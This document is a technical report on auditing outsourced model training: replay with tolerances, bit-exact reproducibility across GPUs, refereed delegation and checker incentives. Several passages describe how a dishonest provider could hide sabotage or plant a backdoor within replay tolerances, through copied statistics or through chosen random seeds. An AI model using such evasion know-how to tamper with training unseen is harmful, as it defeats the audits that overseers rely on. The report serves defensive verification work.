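An auditor could avoid the problem of tolerances for replay by checking whether the gradients the provider reports look like those of an honest run. Nguyen and colleagues tested this idea alongside replay in SciCheck. The verifier first trains a reference model of its own. At every step, both sides record summary figures such as the size and spread of the gradient. The verifier then trains a second model to recognise unusual patterns in these figures, and separately checks one figure called the effective signal:

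η = (mean gradient entry)² / (mean of the squared entries)

If most entries point the same way, η is relatively large. If positive and negative entries cancel, it is close to zero. Suppose a provider sabotages training by reversing the sign of a random share *s* of the entries. This leaves the squares unchanged but multiplies the mean by about 1 − 2*s*, so

η_tampered ≈ (1 − 2*s*)² · η_honest

Reversing 10% of the signs reduces η to 64% of its value in an honest run, and reversing 30% reduces it to 16%. SciCheck rejects a run if its η is below 40% of the verifier's. This check caught every run with 30% or more of the signs reversed. With 10% reversed, it caught no runs on two of the three types of model and 29% of runs on the third.

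Statistical detectors cannot reliably catch a forger who copies figures from real training. Given an honest run and one partly fabricated this way, the detectors rated the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing a different threshold would therefore not help.

Replay works here because a provider can't copy the result of a computation it never did. SciCheck measures the replay error relative to the distance travelled:

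error = ‖w_replayed − w_recorded end‖ / ‖w_replayed − w_start‖

In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the forger's recorded weights did not change during a skipped stretch of training, so the error there was exactly 1. Every fully fabricated stretch that the verifier replayed therefore failed.

The tests covered three types of model with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. They measured the system's F1 score, which combines the share of bad runs caught with the share of rejected runs that were bad. A perfect score is 1, and rejecting every run would score 0.40.

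| Model type | F1, statistics and replay | F1, statistics only | Honest runs rejected, full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.966 | 0.558 | 0% |
| Convolutional network | 0.906 | 0.433 | 4.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.976 | 0.609 | 0% |

Nguyen and colleagues tuned the detectors behind the middle column for use without replay. Replay alone did as well as the full system on the first and third types. On the convolutional network it did slightly better, at 0.922, because the statistics led the full system to reject more honest runs.

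Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining the model, mostly because of the verifier's reference run, which the weaker check needs in full. Replaying ten stretches of 50 steps took less than 1.5 seconds. The verifier also used the reference run to set its replay tolerance, but Su and colleagues' calibration suggests that a few short intervals could be enough for that. For the insurer, whose model has at least 16,000 times as many parameters, the full system would cost more than training the model again.

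SciCheck also shows that a tolerance can be far too loose. Nguyen and colleagues set it at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest replays. For the convolutional network, whose GPU operations were not exactly repeatable, this gave tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84. At a tolerance of 0.84, the verifier accepts a recorded endpoint that is wrong by 84% of the distance the replay travelled. Their verifier accepted the partly fake stretch at a tolerance of 0.65. None of the attacks in these experiments adapted to the check, so a forger who aimed to stay within the tolerance might have done better.

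### How safe a tolerance can be

Xia and colleagues reject tolerances altogether, arguing that an attacker can substantially shift the model through many small differences that each pass. Su and colleagues' results suggest this may be less of a problem if the comparison is detailed enough. In their test on Qwen, 100 tampered steps within the limits typically closed about 0.0014% of the gap between the right answer and the attacker's choice. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of steps, tampering with all 100,000 of the insurer's steps would close only about 1.4% of the gap. This estimate is for one kind of attack and may not hold for others.

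An auditor could also limit the total difference over the whole run. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a GPU does the training while a trusted area of another processor rechecks some of its steps. Every difference that the checker accepts counts against a fixed budget. Because the GPU's operator doesn't know which steps will be rechecked, the differences counted in those steps limit, with high probability, the total accepted over the run. This would prevent a provider from using the full tolerance at every step. But the budget must still cover honest rounding, and it doesn't show what a total change within that budget could do to the model.

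An auditor can also derive the tolerance from the rules of arithmetic instead of measuring honest runs. Adding *K* numbers one after another can produce a rounding error of up to about (*K* − 1) · *u* times the sum of their absolute values, where *u* is the relative error of a single rounding. Adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, reduces the factor *K* − 1 to log₂ *K*, rounded up. For about a million numbers, the factor falls from roughly a million to 20. *DTX* (2026), which describes a chip for training neural networks, uses bounds like these to argue that a tolerance can be rigorous. It also points out that exact matching can miss faults, because two copies of the same faulty calculation agree perfectly. An auditor using the provider's type of GPU and software could reproduce a fault in either one and pass the result, whereas different hardware might expose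 it.

*TAO* (2025) applies a similar idea to each operation in a neural network, but only when the model is answering queries. Training adds the gradient calculation and the optimizer, and errors carry over from one step to the next. Worst-case bounds for a long replay would probably be much larger than the actual errors in an honest run, so a dishonest provider could alter the computation more without being detected. Derived bounds are therefore most useful when the auditor can check small pieces of the computation separately.

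If the tolerance is too loose, taking more samples doesn't help. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) reports this in a different setting, where honest reruns of a language model gave differently worded answers. With a fixed threshold, 27 of 29 fabricated answers passed even though the checker compared each with five reruns. A threshold calculated separately for each case caught 19 of the 29, while the best fixed threshold that also rejected no honest answers caught 9. Rounding errors vary far less than wording, but the result supports Fang and colleagues' objection to fixed tolerances.

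How much this matters to the insurer depends on what it is worried about. A provider that skips steps or uses smaller batches to save money usually changes the result by far more than rounding errors do, so a carefully calibrated tolerance should catch it in any interval the auditor replays. A provider that wants to plant a backdoor can train in full and look for a change small enough to fit within the tolerance. Short intervals and gradient comparisons limit the changes it can hide. They stopped the attacks that Su and colleagues tried, but nobody has proved that they would stop a better one. Su and colleagues recommend the longest interval at which false rejections and the effect of the strongest attack stay within set limits. The insurer can measure false rejections on honest runs, but it can estimate the effect of the strongest attack only from known attacks.

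## Making a replay exact on different machines

An auditor needs a tolerance only because an honest replay can differ from the record. If honest replays always matched the record to the last bit, the auditor could just compare two hashes.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, distinguish repeatable computations from bitwise reproducible ones. A computation is repeatable if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware, such as a laptop processor and a data-centre GPU. The "deterministic mode" in common training software provides only repeatability. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same seed, software version and deterministic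 settings, and got different weights on each type.

### Why machines disagree

Replays differ between machines mainly because the order of additions varies from chip to chip. The remedy is to use the same order on all hardware, even where another would be faster.

Machines can also disagree about a single multiplication and addition. Some instructions compute *a* × *b* + *c* in one go and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1.23 × 1.01 − 1.24 comes to

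rounding once: 1.2423 − 1.24 = 0.0023

rounding twice: 1.24 − 1.24 = 0

When compiling a program for a particular chip, the compiler usually picks whichever version is faster. A reproducible program has to force the same version on every machine.

Subnormal numbers cause another mismatch. These are values so close to zero that the format can store them only with reduced precision, and computing with them is slow. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, whereas Nvidia's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. The Apple chips can't be made to keep them, so Donaghy and colleagues configure the other chips to replace them with zero too. Averages can also differ, because an ordinary processor divides by the number of items while an Nvidia GPU multiplies by a rounded reciprocal. They fix this by multiplying by the same precomputed reciprocal on every machine.

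In large runs, communication between GPUs can also prevent an exact replay. Each GPU computes gradients for its share of the batch, and the cluster then adds them up. In Nvidia's standard communication library, the order of this sum depends on how many GPUs there are and how they are connected. When Donaghy and colleagues repeated such a sum on one device, the result agreed to about one part in 100 billion, but not to the last bit.

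They therefore replaced the library's sums with their own. Within a machine, the GPUs first exchange their gradients without adding anything, and each then adds the pieces it has received in a fixed order. Between machines, the sums follow a fixed pattern of pairs. For six machines with gradients g1 to g6, the pattern is

[(g1 + g2) + (g3 + g4)] + (g5 + g6)

An auditor with a single GPU can compute the six gradients one after another and add them in the same pattern. In a test across six machines, this exchange took the provider 2.8 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for the standard version.

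The random draws and the order of the data must match too, which takes separate measures.

### Using the same GPU and software

ReplayAudit avoids most of these problems because its auditor uses the same type of GPU and software as the provider, so repeatability is enough. Xia and colleagues tested this by replaying 2,100 steps of LoRA fine-tuning, with 900 each on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 300 on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Every step matched to the last bit. On the two smaller models, next-token prediction accuracy stayed within about 0.01 percentage points of ordinary training.

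The deterministic GPU routines that this requires are slower, and the provider has to use them for the whole run because it doesn't know which steps the auditor will choose. The penalty grew with the length of the training texts. These figures include the small cost of hashing and recording:

| Text length (tokens) | Added time per step, 1.5B model | Added time per step, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 18.4% | 13.4% |
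| 1,024 | 37.6% | 25.9% |
| 2,048 | 78.6% | 49.9% |

In the longer runs behind the replay test, determinism added only 9% to 11% to the running time at 512 tokens. The Llama model took 3.8 seconds per step in those runs. At that speed, the insurer's 100,000 steps would take 4.4 days, including roughly ten hours added by determinism. That seems acceptable for short letters, but less so for long documents.

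Xia and colleagues also considered integer arithmetic, which would remove the need for matching hardware. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits in the integer format, so the order of the additions doesn't change the result. But when they tried it on language models, some values overflowed and others were too far apart in size for the format to represent, so they returned to floating point.

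Matching hardware works only if the auditor can get the same hardware. If the provider uses an unusual chip, or updates its software without recording the version, the auditor may be unable to reproduce an honest run.

### Recording the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues use rounding to remove differences between GPUs' results before those differences can spread. The provider and the auditor both compute each layer of the model in 64-bit arithmetic and round the result to 32 bits. Results from two GPUs usually differ only in the extra digits, so they normally round to the same number. The exceptions are values that lie almost exactly halfway between two neighboring 32-bit numbers.

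One of their examples uses 32-bit sums rounded to 16 bits. The provider and the auditor add the same three numbers in different orders:

provider: (10.02 + 13.1628132) + 0.2 = 23.3828144, which rounds to 23.390625

auditor: (10.02 + 0.2) + 13.1628132 = 23.3828125, which rounds to 23.375

The nearest 16-bit numbers are 23.375 and 23.390625, and their midpoint is 23.3828125. The provider's sum is just above the midpoint, so it rounds up. The auditor's sum is exactly at the midpoint, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down. Rounding makes the difference between the two sums more than 8,000 times as large.

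To prevent this, the provider logs which way it rounded. The log has "up" for this value, so the auditor also rounds up and gets 23.390625. But always copying the provider's direction can create a mismatch. Suppose the provider gets 23.375002 and rounds down to 23.375, while the auditor gets 23.374998 and rounds up to 23.375. They already agree, but if the auditor copied "down", it would get 23.359375. The provider therefore logs "ignore" whenever its value is close to a representable number.

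Rounding with the log worked in every pairing of the three GPU types, for both ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) and GPT-2 (117 million), while rounding without it did not. With the log, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the provider and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

The log is large because it has an entry for every number that every layer produces. Each entry has only three possible values, so five fit in a byte, but even after compression one training step needed about 96 megabytes for ResNet-50 and 20 megabytes for GPT-2. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, out of tens or hundreds of millions, but the provider can't tell in advance which ones, so it has to log them all. The GPT-2 test used just 512 tokens per step. For the insurer's larger model and batches, the log would probably take several gigabytes per step, or hundreds of terabytes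 for the run.

A dishonest provider can also manipulate the log. If it knows the auditor's type of GPU, it can find the *n* values that the auditor will compute close to a midpoint and choose a rounding direction for each, which lets it select from up to 2ⁿ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little freedom to plant a backdoor of the provider's choosing, because every one of these models still comes from the specified data and settings. Their argument is plausible, but they leave the question open, and at 20 values per step the insurer's run would contain about two million such values.

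The published correction rule also uses only the recorded direction. An auditor should therefore check that its own value is close to a midpoint before following the log. Otherwise, the provider could record "up" for a value that should clearly round down.

### Emulating the GPU on an ordinary processor

Both methods above slow the provider's training. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) leaves the training unchanged and gives the extra work to the auditor. Its software runs on an ordinary processor and exactly reproduces the results of Tensor Cores, the parts of an Nvidia GPU that multiply matrices.

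Nvidia doesn't fully document how Tensor Cores add and round, so the researchers worked it out by experiment. A Tensor Core multiplies 16-by-16 blocks of numbers, and each entry of the result is a running total plus 16 products. To find the order of addition, they picked a group of these terms, gave them large values that cancelled out, and made the other terms tiny. They then repeated the calculation with the group set to zero. If the two results matched exactly, the chip added that group together before adding anything else.

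On Nvidia's Ampere chips, the only such group was the running total and the first eight products, so the chip adds those nine terms first and the last eight products afterwards. The newer Hopper chips add all 16 products and the running total in a single sum, with one more binary digit of internal precision. Both designs cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. The differences in grouping and precision are enough to make an A100 (Ampere) and an H100 (Hopper) produce different results from the same program.

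The emulator matched the real chips on all 100,000 random blocks in the tests, which covered 16-bit and 8-bit formats. This is strong evidence for single blocks, but an auditor also needs to know how the GPU's software divides a large matrix into blocks. One of the researchers' own examples suggests why. They report that an A100 gives 0.0020 for

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

Under their model of Ampere, the answer would be 0 if all four products were in the same group of eight, because a term as small as 0.001 is lost in a sum containing 65,504. The software may have placed the products in different groups.

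Speed is a bigger obstacle. Hawkeye took between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Apple laptop-class processor. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, so if each of the insurer's letters and its reply together average 512 tokens, one step of full fine-tuning takes about as much computation as 5,700 of these multiplications. Replaying that step would take more than three days, and checking 1,000 steps would take about nine years on one machine. Badash and colleagues suggest that a GPU version would be faster. They have not yet built the emulator into a complete model, and they leave convolutions, attention (the operation that lets a language model relate words to one another) and training on several GPUs to future work. For now, an auditor could use Hawkeye to settle a disagreement about one matrix multiplication, but not to replay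 the insurer's training.

### Fixing the order of every operation

The remaining approach is to rewrite the operations so that they produce the same bits on any supported machine. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a library called RepOps that does this. The company Gensyn developed RepOps as part of a system for settling disputes between providers.

Matrix multiplication shows how RepOps can fix the order without giving up all parallel work. Each entry of the result is a sum:

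C[i, j] = A[i, 1]·B[1, j] + A[i, 2]·B[2, j] + … + A[i, K]·B[K, j]

The entries don't affect one another, so the GPU can compute thousands of them at once, in any order. But within each entry, it adds the products strictly from first to last.

Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary PyTorch, both in 32-bit arithmetic. With RepOps, training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4, an older and smaller GPU. LoRA fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which is close to the insurer's job, took 126% longer on an A100 with more memory. RepOps then supported only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU. Most providers train in 16-bit formats such as bfloat16 (bf16), which are much faster on Tensor Cores, so these figures understate the real slowdown.

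### Open-1B

In September 2026 Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model trained entirely with a newer version of RepOps. It has 1.61 billion parameters, and its training ran for 80,957 steps on 48 H100 GPUs. Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a hash of the batches, parameters, optimizer state and gradients for every step. The run stopped and restarted several times, and each time the researchers could check that the repeated steps gave the original hashes.

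The speed tests, in tokens per second, give a clearer idea of what reproducibility costs in a large run:

| Training method | 8 GPUs | 48 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, bf16 | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, bf16 | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit integers | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| RepOps, 8-bit integers, hash at every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

In the same number format, RepOps was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on eight GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues then used 8-bit integers for most of the matrix multiplications. Integer addition is exact, so Tensor Cores can add the numbers in any order without changing the result. This reduced the slowdown to 6.8 times on eight GPUs and 5.2 times on 48. The slowdown was smaller on 48 GPUs partly because communication between machines also slowed PyTorch down.

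The figure of 5.2 excludes hashing, which took about six seconds per step. With hashing included, the setup used for the real run was 6.7 times slower than ordinary training. The researchers expect to remove most of the hashing time by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

The slowdown limited how much the model could learn. Open-1B trained on 400 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. Its average score on a set of standard tests was 25.4, against 31.9 for OLMo 2. In the 27.8 days of training, the same GPUs running ordinary PyTorch could have processed about 2.7 trillion tokens, roughly 2.3 trillion more. The 8-bit arithmetic may also have hurt the model, since a gap of about 0.2 developed between its loss and that of an ordinary bf16 run with the same recipe.

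In return, anyone can check a step on one machine, including an ordinary PC or a Mac. The auditor:

1. loads the last published checkpoint before the step;
2. rebuilds the batches that the 48 GPUs received;
3. computes each GPU's gradients in turn and adds them in the cluster's order;
4. applies the optimizer and compares the hash with the published one.

Donaghy and colleagues don't report how long this takes. At the speed of their eight-GPU test, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step, and a consumer machine would need longer. Checking the hundredth step after a checkpoint would mean replaying all 100, which would take about 25 hours on an H100. Replaying the whole run on one H100 would take about 2.4 years, so the researchers propose that many volunteers each check a few steps.

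The number of steps outsiders have checked is unknown. Donaghy and colleagues don't report it, and neither does Gensyn in its news announcements, where it presents Open-1B as a model that nobody has to trust. Gensyn is already training a larger successor, open-8b.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What the auditor needs | Cost to the provider | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching hardware | the same type of GPU and the same software | 13% to 50% more time for a 7B model | 300 steps of a 14B model |
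| Rounding log | the log and 64-bit arithmetic | 20% to 40% more time, plus 20 MB per step for GPT-2 | a 117M model |
| Emulation | an ordinary processor and a lot of time | none | single matrix multiplications |
| Fixed-order operations | the same library on any supported machine | 5 to 7 times as much time for Open-1B on 48 GPUs | 80,957 steps of a 1.61B model |

The insurer should probably choose matching hardware, because it needs only one auditor, who can rent the right GPU, and its provider would lose hours instead of weeks. Fixed-order operations make more sense when many people with different machines want to check the same run, or when the parties can't agree on a type of GPU.

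### What an exact match proves

An exact match shows that the recorded result of a step follows from the recorded starting state and batch. There is no tolerance for the provider to exploit or the auditor to calibrate. Honest providers no longer risk losing a deposit because a tolerance was slightly too tight, though they can still fail if a chip malfunctions or their software differs from the agreed version. Two parties who disagree can also find the first step where their results differ just by comparing hashes.

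An exact match doesn't show that the software both sides run is correct. The provider and the auditor both depend on RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. While developing Open-1B, they found that their 8-bit attention code was returning zero gradients for part of the model. An auditor using the same code would have got the same zeros and passed the step.

Exactness also doesn't help with steps that nobody replays. Donaghy and colleagues write that a single final hash proves they trained the model as declared, but this is true only once someone has replayed every step. If one of Open-1B's steps had been false, volunteers who replayed 1,000 steps at random would have had about a 1.2% chance of finding it. They would also have to report honestly, since they could claim to have checked a step without running it.

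## Settling a dispute between two recomputations

Auditors can lie or make mistakes too. If an auditor tells the insurer that step 61,805 is wrong, the provider can reply that the auditor used the wrong software or works for a competitor. The insurer has the same problem if it orders the whole run from a second provider and gets different weights. *Game of Coding* (2026) notes that in computing networks whose members may cheat, a false result and a false challenge look alike from outside. The insurer could train the model itself to find out who is right, but it hired a provider to avoid doing that.

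### Refereed delegation

*Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a method called refereed delegation. The client gives the same job to two or more providers and can identify the correct result as long as at least one is honest.

Both providers start training from the same state and hash the state after each step. If their final hashes differ, there must be a step that they began in the same state and ended in different ones. At least one of them computed that step wrongly, and a referee can find out which by repeating it.

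A binary search finds the step quickly. Suppose one of the insurer's two providers skipped the update at step 61,805, so that the states differ from then on. The referee asks both for the hash halfway through the run, then keeps halving the range:

| Round | Compare the states after step | Hashes | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | same | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| 2 | 75,000 | different | 50,000 to 75,000 |
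| 3 | 62,500 | different | 50,000 to 62,500 |
| 4 | 56,250 | same | 56,250 to 62,500 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 17 at most | | | 61,804 to 61,805 |

Since 2¹⁷ is 131,072, a run of 100,000 steps takes at most 17 rounds.

The same search then works inside the step, which consists of many operations such as matrix multiplications. If the step has 10,000 operations, at most 14 more rounds will find one where the providers agree on the inputs but not on the output, and the referee computes only that operation.

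An honest provider wins wherever the search ends, because it computed every state it reported. A dishonest provider can invent hashes, but this only changes which of its false claims the referee tests. The provider must not be able to revise earlier answers, so Srivastava and colleagues have both sides commit to their checkpoints in a Merkle tree and run the search down the tree. In their version, an auditor retrains the model and challenges the provider, which fails if it doesn't answer in time. A judge with little computing power can then penalise the provider for bad training or the auditor for a false alarm.

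### Verde

Arun and colleagues adapted refereed delegation to neural networks in Verde. The client specifies the starting weights, the data, the settings and the model's operations in a fixed order. Two or more providers train the model. The referee, who may be the client, has the specification and the data but can't train the model. If the providers return more than two different results, the referee settles the dispute two results at a time.

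**Finding the step.** Hashing the full state after every step would be slow. For an 8-billion-parameter model and its optimizer state, one hash took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor, so 100,000 of them would take 17 days. Verde's providers therefore save and hash only a few checkpoints during training, and add finer ones if there is a dispute. The insurer's providers could proceed like this:

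1. During training, each saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, 100 in all. In a dispute, both send the referee all 100 hashes, and it finds the first one that differs.
2. Both rerun the 1,000 steps before that checkpoint, hashing every tenth state.
3. Both rerun the ten steps before the first difference, hashing every state.

Each provider reruns 1,010 steps, about 1% of the training. At the 3.8 seconds per step that Xia and colleagues measured for LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model, this would take about an hour. Sending 100 short hashes at once is easier than going back and forth, so the search uses three exchanges instead of 17.

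The checkpoints take up more space than the hashes. For full fine-tuning in 32-bit arithmetic, 100 copies of the parameters alone fill about 3.2 terabytes, and storing AdamW's averages too would triple that. Using 20 checkpoints at each level instead of 100 cuts storage to a fifth, but each provider then has to rerun more than 5% of the training.

**Finding the operation.** For the disputed step, each provider lists every operation in the forward pass, the gradient calculation and the optimizer update. Each entry records the type of operation, its connections to other operations, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. A checkpoint's hash is the Merkle root of this list for the step that produced it, so a provider can't tell one story in the first search and another in the second. The referee finds the first entry that differs, and what it does next depends on the difference:

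- If the operation or its connections differ, the referee compares them with the client's specification.
- If an input differs, the referee traces it to its source. For a value from the starting checkpoint, it asks for a Merkle proof, which only the honest provider can supply. For the output of an earlier operation, it looks up that operation's entry, on which the providers already agree.
- If only an output differs, the referee obtains the inputs and computes the operation.

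Only the last case requires the referee to do any of the model's arithmetic. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Even the largest operation in a typical language model splits into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. To repeat the whole step, the referee would have to load a checkpoint of up to 96 gigabytes for the insurer's model.

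If at least one provider is honest, the referee accepts its result and can prove that every different result is wrong. This holds even if four providers agree on a false result and only one disputes it. If all of them are dishonest, the referee still accepts one of the false results.

The published measurements cover hashing and the RepOps library, which makes results identical across machines, but not the cost of a complete dispute. RepOps made LoRA fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter model take 2.26 times as long, so two such runs would cost about 4.5 times as much as one ordinary run. Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times the ordinary cost, but that may be optimistic for large runs. Even without hashing, Open-1B's training took 5.2 times as long as ordinary training on 48 GPUs and 6.8 times as long on eight, so two runs would cost about 10 to 14 times as much as one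 ordinary run. If both providers instead used the same type of GPU and the same software, two runs would cost about 2.3 to 3 times as much.

Verde is also used outside training. In August 2025 Gensyn introduced Judge, a system built on Verde that evaluates the outputs of AI models.

### Why the results have to match exactly

Suppose the insurer's two providers use different GPUs without any of the methods for exact replay. Rounding makes their states differ after step 1, so the search stops there and never reaches the skipped update at step 61,805. The referee then computes a harmless multiplication from step 1 on its own machine. It may reject both providers because its result matches neither, or reject the honest one because the dishonest one happened to use similar hardware. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that this kind of nondeterminism makes the procedure fail every time.

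*TAO*, which checks a model's answers to queries, allows a tolerance for each operation instead of requiring exact equality. The challenger searches for the first part of the computation where the outputs differ from its own by more than the differences measured between honest runs on GPUs. On four models, the search took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as it takes to answer the query once. In tests on three of the models, honest answers caused no disputes.

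The method is harder to apply to training. *TAO* suggests searching first over the training steps and then within a single step, but two honest runs can drift so far apart by step 50,000 that a tolerance would be meaningless. The challenger would have to restart regularly from the provider's checkpoints, as in a spot check.

A tolerance also weakens the guarantee. *TAO* offers two ways to decide whether the last remaining operation is within bounds. Bounds derived from the rules of arithmetic need no vote, but they let up to 2.4% of targeted attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model succeed. Tighter bounds based on measurements stopped all of the attacks, but they require a vote by a committee with an honest majority.

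### Paying for a second run

Refereed delegation requires the client to pay for the training at least twice, but it catches even a single bad step if the second provider is honest. A spot check of 1% of the steps would catch a backdoor confined to seven steps only 7% of the time.

A client with many jobs could save money by repeating only some of them. If the insurer repeated one job in ten, chosen at random after delivery, it would spend about 10% more and have a 10% chance of catching any particular dishonest job. Spot-checking 10% of the steps in every job is a better use of the same computation, leaving aside the extra replay from checkpoints. The chance of catching a dishonest job is still 10% if it has one bad step, but rises to 52% if it has seven. A full second run makes most sense when the client already suspects a particular model or the model is unusually important.

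The second half of Verde is useful even without a second run. When a spot check fails, the auditor and the provider already agree on the starting state, because it comes from the provider's sealed record. They only need to find the first step and operation where they differ, and the referee can then settle the dispute with little computation. This protects the provider from a false accusation, though it doesn't protect the client from an auditor who passes a bad step.

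The insurer also has to find a second party with enough hardware and, unless it uses a library like RepOps, the right type of GPU. That party will see the model and the claims letters. Srivastava and colleagues point out that if the base model is closed, only auditors the provider is willing to share the weights with can take part. They suggest a non-profit organisation or a competing provider as the auditor.

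### Collusion and copying

If both providers return the same false result, no dispute arises and the client accepts the result. Arun and colleagues therefore call for a large pool of providers who are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, as could happen if they rented machines in the same data centre. Xia and colleagues exclude collusion between provider and auditor from their threat model.

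Two providers who cheat independently will usually get different results, because there are many ways to train a model wrongly. They could still match if both took the same obvious shortcut, such as returning the base model unchanged, which the insurer can rule out by comparing the returned weights with the base model's.

The second provider might also copy the first one's result instead of training. To prevent this, both should commit to their results before either reveals anything. Each should hash its result together with its own name and a random salt. Without the name, the second provider could copy the first one's commitment, wait for the first to open it, and then reveal the same values.

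### False challenges and idle checkers

In many proposed systems, the client accepts the result unless somebody challenges it within a set time, instead of ordering a second run. A false challenge forces an honest provider to rerun part of the training and delays payment. *TAO* discourages false challenges by requiring deposits from both sides. The loser forfeits money, and a successful challenger receives a share of it. If a rerun costs $800 and the challenger gets half of the forfeit, the forfeit has to exceed $1,600 for a justified challenge to be profitable.

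But a challenger has to do the rerun before it knows whether a challenge is justified. *opML* (2024), which describes a system for checking machine-learning results posted to a blockchain, calculates when this is worthwhile. If checking costs *c*, and the checker is better off by *G* for catching a cheat than for missing it, a rational checker checks only if

Pr(provider cheats) > *c* / *G*

If a rerun costs $800 and catching a cheat gains the checker $16,000, checking pays only when the provider cheats on more than 5% of its jobs. Nobody has a financial reason to check a provider that cheats on 4%. Raising the reward lowers the threshold, but never to zero. If the audit deters all cheating, checkers earn nothing by checking, and once they stop, cheating pays again. *It Takes Two* (2024) calls this the verifier's dilemma. One remedy is to plant irregularities in the work and pay checkers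 for finding them, but the expected payments have to cover the cost of checking.

Refereed delegation with two paid runs largely avoids the dilemma. A checker asked only whether a result is correct can answer "yes" without doing any work. But a second provider has to commit to a hash, and unless it can copy the first provider's, it has to train the model to get that hash.

Blockchain rollups process transactions elsewhere and post the results to a main blockchain, where they can be disputed. *Looking for Attention* (2025) stresses that an honest party has to be watching and ready to start a dispute. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) adds that this party needs enough funds to take part. In its example, each side makes 21 moves and usually gets a week of thinking time. The insurer's contract should set similar deadlines and say whether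 the insurer can use the model during a dispute.

### One honest party or an honest majority

Su and colleagues rely on a committee instead of a referee. Each member replays the selected intervals, and the majority decides. Suppose every party is honest with the same probability, independently of the others:

| Chance that each party is honest | At least one of two | At least three of five | At least one of five |
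|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 94% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 84% | 68% | 99% |
| 40% | 64% | 32% | 92% |

Two providers with a referee are safer than a committee of five in every row of the table, but the committee takes much less computation. It added about 14% in Su and colleagues' million-step example, compared with at least 100% for a second full run. The provider can also train at full speed, because the committee tolerates rounding differences. However, a dishonest majority of the committee can pass a bad run or reject a good one, while a single honest provider can prove its case to a referee.

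The figures are too optimistic if the parties are connected. If one company secretly controls both providers, the chance that at least one is honest is no higher than with a single provider.

### Dividing the work among volunteers

For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each certify individual steps. The run had 80,957 steps, so 80,957 checks would cover it if someone assigned each step to a different volunteer. If volunteers chose steps at random, many would pick the same ones, and about 37% of the steps would still be unchecked after 80,957 checks. Covering them all would take about 962,000 checks on average.

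Giving each volunteer a whole stretch of 100 steps between checkpoints would be more efficient, since checking the last step of a stretch means replaying the others anyway. There are 810 stretches, and each takes about a day on an H100, so 810 volunteers could cover the run in about a day if each took a different one. If they chose stretches at random, covering the run would take about 5,900 volunteers on average.

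These numbers assume that every volunteer does the work. If half of them report success without running anything, each stretch needs 17 randomly selected volunteers, or nearly 14,000 in total, for a 99% chance that every stretch has at least one honest checker. False alarms are less of a problem, because anyone can repeat the disputed step from the published checkpoint.

This approach suits a public model with public data. In the insurer's case, every volunteer assigned a 100-step stretch would receive the model and 3,200 letters about customers' claims.

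## Who chooses the random numbers

The seed determines the order of the letters, the random part of a LoRA add-on's starting weights and which parts of the network dropout switches off. If the specification lets the provider pick the seed, the provider can train with many seeds, keep the model it likes best and hand over a correct record of that run. A full replay or a second run can show that the provider followed the specification at all 100,000 steps, but not whether it tried other seeds.

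Suppose 1% of seeds happen to produce a model that is unusually generous to one repair firm. With a fair seed, the insurer has a 1% chance of getting such a model. If the provider may try 200 seeds and report one, the chance that at least one of them produces it is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Training 200 times costs 200 times as much, so a provider that wants to save money won't do it. But it could instead train once to step 99,000 and then try 200 different orders for the last 1,000 steps, which takes as much computation as two more full runs. If it only cares where certain letters fall in the order, it can try seeds without training at all.

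A provider can do more by designing the random numbers than by relying on luck. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that maliciously chosen randomness can give some kinds of models a hidden backdoor. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that the order of the training data alone can shape what a model learns. Checking afterwards whether the starting weights look random is not enough, because such statistical tests are loose enough for a provider to exploit, as Choi and colleagues point out.

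### Four ways to choose a seed

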